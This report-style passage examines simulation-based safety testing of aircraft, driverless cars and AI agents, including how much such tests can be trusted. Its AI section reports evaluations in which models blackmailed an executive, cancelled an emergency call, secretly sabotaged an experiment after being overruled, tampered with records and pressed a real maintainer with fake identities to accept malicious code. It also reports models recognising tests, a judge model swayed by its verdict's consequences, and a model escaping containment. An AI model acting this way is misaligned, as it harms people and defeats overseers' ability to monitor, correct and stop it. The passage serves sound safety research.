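Later monitors look inside the driving software. ThirdEye, from 2022, examines which parts of the image the neural network is using. Others measure uncertainty, either by training several networks and checking how much they disagree, or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Stocco concludes that measuring uncertainty allows fast and accurate prediction. The methods compared took between 2.5 and 263 milliseconds per image, which counts toward the time to detect. The slowest could not keep up with a camera that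 takes ten images a second.

When a monitor only guides a simulation, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of computing, but on a motorway it could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Naziri and Stocco's method uses predicted risk to choose which moments of a simulation to rerun. It exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.4 times as fast.

Designers also have to choose how far ahead a monitor looks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts whether the car can still complete its trip safely and switches to a fallback plan if not. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead, and the paper recommends four steps as the best compromise. The paper also measures false alarms by running the monitor on drives with no injected fault.

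| Steps ahead | False rejections | Fallbacks per run | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.17 | 83% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.67 | 67% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.50 | 83% |
| 6 | 11% | 1.50 | 67% |
| 8 | 2% | 0.33 | 100% |

False rejections increased as the monitor looked further ahead, up to six steps, as one would expect when it acts on less certain predictions. At eight steps, however, they fell back to 2% and every trip succeeded, which does not fit the recommendation of four steps. The averages for fallbacks and completed trips are all consistent with only six runs per setting. If there were only six, the difference between 67% and 100% is two trips, and the experiment is too small to show which setting is best.

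## The Boeing 737 MAX: recovery times assumed and measured in simulators

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would counter a faulty automatic system within about four seconds. In the simulator tests behind that analysis, Boeing reproduced the unwanted movement of the aircraft's tail but left out the sensor failure that would cause it and the resulting alarms. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, the pilots took more than twice the assumed time to start moving the tail back.

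### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose further up when it is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

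NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the angle still appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew turned off electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches.

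Such sensors fail often enough for designers to expect it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged the sensors on US aircraft.

### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance allows pilots one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. According to Bellamy (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should have no trouble overcoming. In ten seconds it would move 2.7 degrees.

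Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, trim against it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. It therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four categories, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" rating did not require MCAS to use a second sensor, so Boeing's estimate of how fast pilots would react helped determine how well the software was protected against a faulty sensor.

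After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times, and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel said the assumptions were decades old.

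### What the simulator tests left out

For the tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to an unwanted activation regardless of the cause.

This approach sensibly lets one test stand for many possible faults, but a false angle reading also has other effects. On the accident flights, it set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. These warnings began around take-off, before the crews retracted the flaps and MCAS could activate, so the pilots were already dealing with one emergency when the second began, while Boeing's test pilots faced only the second.

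Accounts of the tests differ on how fast the simulated stabiliser moved. The NTSB describes the movement as consistent with MCAS in speed and duration, while BNN Bloomberg reports that Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions only at 0.20 degrees per second. At that speed, the stabiliser moves 0.8 degrees in four seconds, a quarter less than MCAS would move it.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. That is reasonable only if the crew fully reverses each activation. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.7 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back 2.2, then after five activations and corrections it is 2.5 degrees out of place, almost as far as after one uncorrected activation. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

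In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, another asked what a faulty angle-of-attack reading would do. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A simulator run with a false sensor reading could have answered the question.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

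Boeing had evidence by November 2012 that a pilot could respond slowly. Two of its pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a wind-up turn, which the pilot keeps tightening. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the failure "catastrophic", because the aircraft had gained too much speed to bring under control.

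An engineer asked colleagues whether trained pilots would respond fast enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume some would not and treat the failure as catastrophic. Boeing chose "hazardous" for this manoeuvre, citing four seconds as a typical reaction time. It repeated both results in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last more than a year after the FAA certified the aircraft.

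At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received those documents. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing any of the documents with the FAA. The rules did not require it to share them. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme, said he first learned of the result while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

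The committee treats the test as a missed warning, and I agree, although it is weak evidence of how often pilots would be slow. With one slow pilot out of two, the true share of slow pilots could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Boeing's documents also place the wind-up turn outside the normal flight conditions to which the "major" rating applied. But the "typical" four seconds seems to have come largely from the other pilot, so it was no better supported. Boeing could have tested 20 more pilots, preferably from airlines.

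### What the crews did

The table compares the assumption and the simulator results with three real flights. Pilots could interrupt MCAS by trimming against it, so if an activation ran for its full nine or ten seconds, nobody had trimmed against it by then. The times therefore run from the start of the unwanted movement to the first use of the trim or cutout switches. The pilots may have pulled back on the column sooner.

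| Case | First correction | Cutout switches |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | 4 seconds | Expected if the movement continued |
| Simulator, faster pilot | About 4 seconds | Used |
| Simulator, slower pilot | More than 10 seconds | Used too late |
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | At least 10 seconds | Used after several activations |
| Lion Air flight 610 | At least 10 seconds | Not used |
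| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 | About 12 seconds | Used after the second activation |

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. After the first two MCAS activations, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept the system off. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each activation but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

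On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS activated for nine seconds. The captain began to trim about three seconds after it stopped, and only partly reversed its effect. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. That stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the trim motor's power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

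A tester who stopped timing when the crew used the cutout switches would have recorded a recovery on this flight, although the aircraft never returned to a safe state.

### Boeing's and the FAA's explanations

Boeing said it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft and based them on FAA guidance. After the first crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system." Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. When the committee asked about the ten-second result, the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, replied that the agency had known an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots already trained for.

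The flight before the Lion Air accident gives this defence some support, because its crew used the switches and landed safely. However, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and helped them. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, four months after the FAA had sent airlines a directive emphasising the runaway procedure, but their aircraft still crashed.

An MCAS failure was also harder to recognise than Boeing and the FAA suggested. Boeing expected pilots to identify a runaway from continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed against it and waited five seconds before starting again. Mica Endsley, a human factors expert and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the cues differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to remove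 it from the flight manual. The FAA also deleted the name from its directive after the first crash. Dickson said the agency wanted crews to concentrate on the procedure rather than try to diagnose MCAS.

### What a test pilot's time can show

Recovery time depends on how surprised the pilot is, how much else they have to do and how many alarms are going off at once. A test pilot assessing one failure in a simulator has an advantage on all three, so such a pilot's four-second recovery is best read as a lower limit on what airline crews would need. The ten-second result is more informative because it shows that even a professional in a planned test could be too slow.

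The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and delayed their responses. Most modern airliners have a central display that helps pilots decide which alert to deal with first, but the FAA had let Boeing leave it off the 737 MAX. A separate alert should have told pilots that the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the aircraft.

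To measure a realistic recovery time, a tester would have to make the simulated sensor fail and let the false reading produce all its effects, starting at take-off. The pilots should come from airlines and not know what will go wrong. Only a pilot's first attempt is a surprise, so the tester needs many pilots, each tested once.

An adversarial search would also have needed to vary the pilot's response time. Suppose the simulated pilot always used the cutout switches after four seconds, much as the pilots in the ACAS X simulator always responded after five. The search could try a million sensor faults, and MCAS would never move the stabiliser more than about 1 degree. If the search could also vary the delay, it would soon try ten seconds, and the engineers would have to ask how likely that delay was.

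### What the rules require

In 2019, US rules already required a manufacturer's analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action they would have to take. But the FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to require an analysis that accounted for them, for the 737 MAX and all other airliners, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no adequate methods existed.

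Progress on the guidance has been slow. In May 2023 a working group at a manufacturers' association was still developing proposals on whether and how regulators could adopt such recommendations (GAMA, 2023). The law on disclosure changed sooner, and since December 2020 manufacturers have had to describe to the FAA the workings and possible failures of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

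Boeing also changed the aircraft. The safety issues the FAA (2022) reviewed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so safety depends much less on how quickly the pilots respond.

### Drivers who have stopped watching the road

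Carmakers now have to measure the same kind of response in ordinary drivers. They are developing "eyes-off" systems, which would let a driver read or watch a film until the car asks for help. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that no passenger car in production has one. General Motors plans to introduce its version in 2028, and several competitors have similar targets.

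At its technical centre in Michigan, General Motors has put hundreds of volunteers in real cars surrounded by a simulated road. Researchers track the volunteers' eye movements, heart rate and sweating, and measure how many seconds they need to take full control. They distract the volunteers by having them play Candy Crush for a high score, then interrupt the game. They also check that volunteers do not take over when the car can manage by itself, since an unnecessary takeover carries risks too.

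This is closer to real use than Boeing's tests, because the participants are ordinary drivers whose attention is on something else. Surprise is harder to reproduce, because a volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen, while an owner may have gone months without an alert. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car travels 120 metres in four seconds and 360 metres in the 12 seconds that the Ethiopian captain needed.

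Even a large study reveals little about the slowest drivers. If 300 volunteers all responded in time to one unexpected alert, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 1% of drivers would be late. The share of late drivers matters less if the car can stop safely without their help, just as pilots' response times would have mattered less if MCAS had used a second sensor.

Researchers also need to know whether people drive in a simulator as they do on the road. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) rebuilt scenes from drone recordings of German motorways in the CARLA simulator and had 25 people drive through them. When another car cut in, the participants braked realistically in 89% of cases. Simple lane changes also matched the recordings well. Manoeuvres that required planning matched poorly, because participants started them too early on average and in 26% of cases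 did not carry them out at all.

Rebling and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the simulator, which had a narrow field of view and showed nothing behind the car. A driver who has just looked up to take over may have to choose between braking and changing lanes, and cannot choose safely without knowing what is behind. Their results support using such a simulator to study how drivers brake once they are watching the road, but give much less support for using it to measure how long a distracted driver needs to understand the traffic and decide what to do.

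## Language-model agents in simulated emergencies

General Motors tests drivers because its cars will still need a person to take over, but many AI agents work without anyone in that role. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, edit files and run programs as well as answer questions. Like carmakers, developers of agents test in simulation because nobody can list every situation their systems will meet, and some mistakes would do real harm. In the best-known test, from June 2025, most of the models could be led to cancel an emergency call and leave a fictional executive to die. Newer models do better in some of these tests, but they are also better at recognising that they are being tested.

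### An office made of text

A language-model agent perceives its surroundings as text, such as emails, lists of files and the output of programs, so the simulator only has to produce believable text. Testers invent a company, its staff and their messages, and provide tools whose results come from a script or another language model. A disturbance can be anything in that text, such as an email announcing that the company will replace the agent. A safety property might be that the agent never cancels a genuine emergency call.

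Tests of language-model agents do not have to simulate the camera images and tyre grip that cause much of the reality gap for cars. However, while driving software in a simulator cannot hit a real pedestrian, a language-model agent uses the same commands in the simulation as in real work, so a wrongly connected tool can turn a test into a real event. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four such incidents in cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

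### The executive in the server room

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic and its collaborators, tested 16 leading models from several developers in invented companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read company messages and send emails without approval. It learned that the company planned to replace it, that the company's plans conflicted with its goal, or both. In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

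In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The building's system had automatically called for help, and the model could cancel the call. The model had been instructed to do so only for false alarms, such as drills. A majority of the 16 models were still willing to cancel the call when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goal.

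The researchers warned that this scenario was even more contrived than the blackmail one and extremely unlikely to occur in exactly this form. They had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful choice unusually obvious. They knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

In a variation on the blackmail test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. Because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap suggests that such tests could understate how often a model would misbehave in a real situation.

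Developers have since replaced the models that produced these rates. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, and its later model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for failures in new situations.

### One model tests another

They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. A researcher describes a scenario, and the auditor model plays every part in it except the system under test, including the user, the colleagues and the tools, adapting to that system's replies. A third model, the judge, then reads the record and decides whether a failure occurred. Researchers also read the records and revise the scenario to bring out clearer failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has also automated the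 first step by using a program to generate 100 scenario descriptions.

In one scenario from the 2026 study, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Ten of the other 11 models never did so in a total of 200 runs. But several of them failed in another scenario, in which a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in six and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. A ranking of the models would therefore depend on the scenario.

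As in the searches over traffic and sensor noise, earlier results guide later tests. But adaptive stress testing could also rank failures by likelihood, because radar records supplied the probability of each manoeuvre. Nobody has a comparable model of how often an agent will find evidence of fraud on its user's laptop. An audit can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues give the same warning about the failure rates they report. They developed each scenario against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had looked for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

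Coverage is also harder to measure. A tester can calculate the largest untested gap between braking forces, but not between office disputes, because the differences between disputes are not numerical. There is no miss distance to guide the search either. As a rough substitute, AISI counted how many of five stages an agent completed on the way from investigating an outsider to sending malicious code.

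### A judge with a stake in the verdict

A computer can check whether two aircraft came too close, but deciding whether an agent deceived its employer takes judgement, and the judge model can be wrong. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in one out of 20 clean runs, a model that never fails has a 64% chance of at least one reported failure in a 20-run test. The error bars published with the 2026 rates leave out this kind of error, so a result of one failure in 20 runs means little until a person has read the record.

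The judge's errors can also depend on the stated consequences of its verdict. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 records in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to report whether the agent had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. In some prompts, the researchers added that developers would use records marked "no" to train future models not to refuse. With those prompts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, the model's error rate fell to 16.7%.

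A stricter definition of following an instruction reduced the figure from 85.6% to 6.7%, but mostly because the model declined to give a usable answer. Judges from other developers made far fewer such errors. However, the records all showed a Claude model refusing, and the researchers had not searched as hard for subjects that might sway the other judges.

In safety tests, the judge model may share a bias with the agent under test. If both are biased against an experiment, the agent may sabotage it and the judge may fail to report the sabotage. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text could still share some errors.

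### Tests that the system can recognise

Unlike a braking system, which behaves the same whether the pedestrian is a person or a dummy, a language model may behave differently in a simulation because it can pick up signs of a test, such as an implausible email or a tool that returns overly neat results. This can distort the results in two opposite ways. The model may behave better than it would in real work if it recognizes that its conduct is being tested, so the test misses failures. It may also treat harmful actions as harmless if it recognizes that its surroundings are simulated, so the test produces failures that would not occur in real work.

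*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use when asked. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer scored higher than that developer's older ones. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, these scores don't show whether they consider it while working.

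Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of six models, a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's conduct because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

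The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight, a similar rate.

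An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a clearer effect. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is better evidence of cause than comparing runs by what the model wrote, because the researchers changed the recognition themselves. But the suppression may have had side effects, so the rate may differ when the model believes a situation is real. The findings are compatible if what a model writes about being tested is a poor guide to what it has recognised.

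### When the target was a real person

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of models' hacking skills in July 2026, run on an invented network with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. During the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, including nine of Mythos 5's 43. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the people it targeted as part of the exercise.

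*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, replayed the episode in a simulation to test the obvious defence that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. During long tasks, software replaces an agent's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

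Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every sampled run, even with all 16 statements about the victim. When the researchers instead asked it about the situation, it needed only about four statements to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

Developers also cannot replace these simulations with a questionnaire, because a model's answers can differ from its actions. Five other models said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, and then often attacked in the replay. For some of them, this mismatch depended on the wording of the question.

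The researchers then ran eight models through the 100 generated scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate target and had already failed to reach it several times.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason written for not doing so | Wrote that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful | 89% |
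| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two zeros at the bottom have different meanings. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack more often where there were fewer obstacles. It did attack often in the replay, which began with most of the preparation done. So did Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, despite their low rates here. As with the starting positions in the aircraft search, where a test begins can affect the result as much as which system is tested.

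Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, possibly because training had improved them, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

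GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, nearly always wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would act the same way towards a real person. The researchers still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice. Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as simulated, so a developer who dismissed every failure that came with such a statement would have dismissed one involving a real person.

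Observing agents as they do real work avoids part of the problem, but it provides evidence only after the agent has access to real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of one long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

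### Thirty-five seconds

The damage agents can do depends partly on how quickly someone notices and stops them. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The 35 seconds between a halt order and the agent stopping covers only part of the time to recover and none of the time to detect. For detection, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that window. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and someone ordered a halt at once, the 35 seconds would be about 2% of the total time. An agent that acted every five seconds would take 360 actions before the alert and seven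 more before it stopped.

AISI's incident took much longer to detect. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the first alert came at least two days later, on the morning of 28 July. AISI then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A 35-second halt would have saved most of that hour but would not have sped up detection. The alert came from general security monitoring, which had flagged unusual data leaving the system, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. It has since said it is introducing this.

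Monitoring will not always give an early warning. OpenAI's system relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrongly justified its actions in its reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged those actions. A failure like that could go undetected indefinitely.

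Stopping an agent's output does not undo what it has already done. After AISI shut down its runs, it still had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people they had contacted. By the definition used for the Cruise car, recovery was not complete until the removal and notifications were done.

The 35-second figure also holds only if the stop works. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one halt in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 consecutive successful halts under conditions like those of a real emergency. Even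 then, the result would apply only to OpenAI's research computers, not to agents that customers run elsewhere.

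## The 2026 UN regulation and ISO specification: judging whether a simulator can be trusted

Regulators must decide whether to approve a driverless car even though no test can prove that it will never fail and nobody can fully check a simulator against fatal crashes. In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for these decisions. The rules require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its car is safe enough, and to show why the simulator that produced much of that evidence can be trusted. They set no numerical pass mark for the simulator or for test coverage, so much depends on the judgment of the officials who review the argument.

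### What the manufacturer has to provide

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 set matching technical requirements for two groups of countries. They cover any system that can do all the driving under some conditions, including "eyes-off" motorway systems that may ask the driver to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

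The manufacturer has to write a safety case, with claims about the car, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim is that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Auditors also inspect the manufacturer's safety management system, the required procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, and that manufacturers must monitor their cars after release and report how they perform. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

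The draft required the car to obey traffic rules, so driving past a stopped school bus, as in the failures described earlier, would break the regulation even if nobody got hurt. It also required the car to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise, which would have ruled out the Cruise car's attempt to pull over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, questioned both requirements, arguing that traffic laws vary from place to place and often require judgement, and that emergency services may take a long time to arrive.

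### Where the rules apply

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which conflicts with this timetable.

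The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate agreement from 1998 and has no legal force of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, established it by consensus on 24 June, while three abstained. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the 1998 agreement should now start a process for adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot.

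China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. In January, China's representative told the UN working group that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

The United States voted for the global regulation but has no federal safety rule for automated driving. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after they are on the road. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases and validation, and is taking comments until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Meanwhile, it has trimmed its binding vehicle safety standards, publishing 14 final rules in June 2026 that remove obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

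Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants independent experts to check any safety case, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, commenting on the same draft, argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical means to approve cars before sale. The Alliance adds that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the rules. If so, this is also a problem for Europe and Japan, where approval will depend on such assessments.

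### Coverage becomes a legal duty

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the clauses of Regulation No. 185 that deal with coverage. In the safety case, the manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries" and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. A safety case without reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions does not count as robust.

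The clauses that Foretellix quotes require only "reasonable" coverage, by a measure and a target that the manufacturer proposes. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further in its summary, saying that developers must "prove" coverage and that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. But miles do count, because road testing is one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors combine. The coverage requirement is not entirely new. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already aimed to provide criteria for judging whether a manufacturer had addressed the relevant traffic scenarios.

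The regulation therefore meets part of Sifakis's demand, since manufacturers must now state a coverage criterion. But it does not supply a theory for deciding which criterion is right, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a manufacturer describes its operational design domain with six types of road, five kinds of weather and four kinds of lighting, which makes 120 combinations. If the car has passed a test in 114 of them, coverage is 95%. An assessor then points out that "rain" should be two categories, light and heavy, and that all the rain tests used light rain. There are now 144 combinations, and coverage falls to 79%, although the car and the tests are the same.

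A condition missing from the list does not lower the coverage figure. If nobody thought of police officers directing traffic by hand, the manufacturer can report full coverage without having tested for them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft does not define how many scenarios are sufficient, which leaves manufacturers with "an infinite test space". Both problems come from the word "reasonable", and a fixed number of scenarios would not solve them, because manufacturers could meet it by describing the road in less detail.

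### Checking the simulator step by step

The European Union has had rules for judging simulators since 2022, in an annex to the same regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, a March 2026 amendment, added requirements for automated parking but left the simulator rules unchanged. The United Nations has also included principles for judging simulators in a regulation on driver assistance.

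The aim is to show that the simulator is credible, meaning good enough for a stated use. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the European Commission's research centre, divides this work into five steps.

The first is management, which requires the manufacturer to know which version of each model produced which result, where the data came from, and whether the people running the simulator are competent. If engineers replace the tyre model, their earlier comparisons with track tests are little evidence that the new one is accurate.

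The next step is to describe the simulator and its limits. A team with tyre measurements from dry and wet asphalt should state that its results do not apply to ice. This matters most when someone else later uses the simulator for a purpose its makers did not intend.

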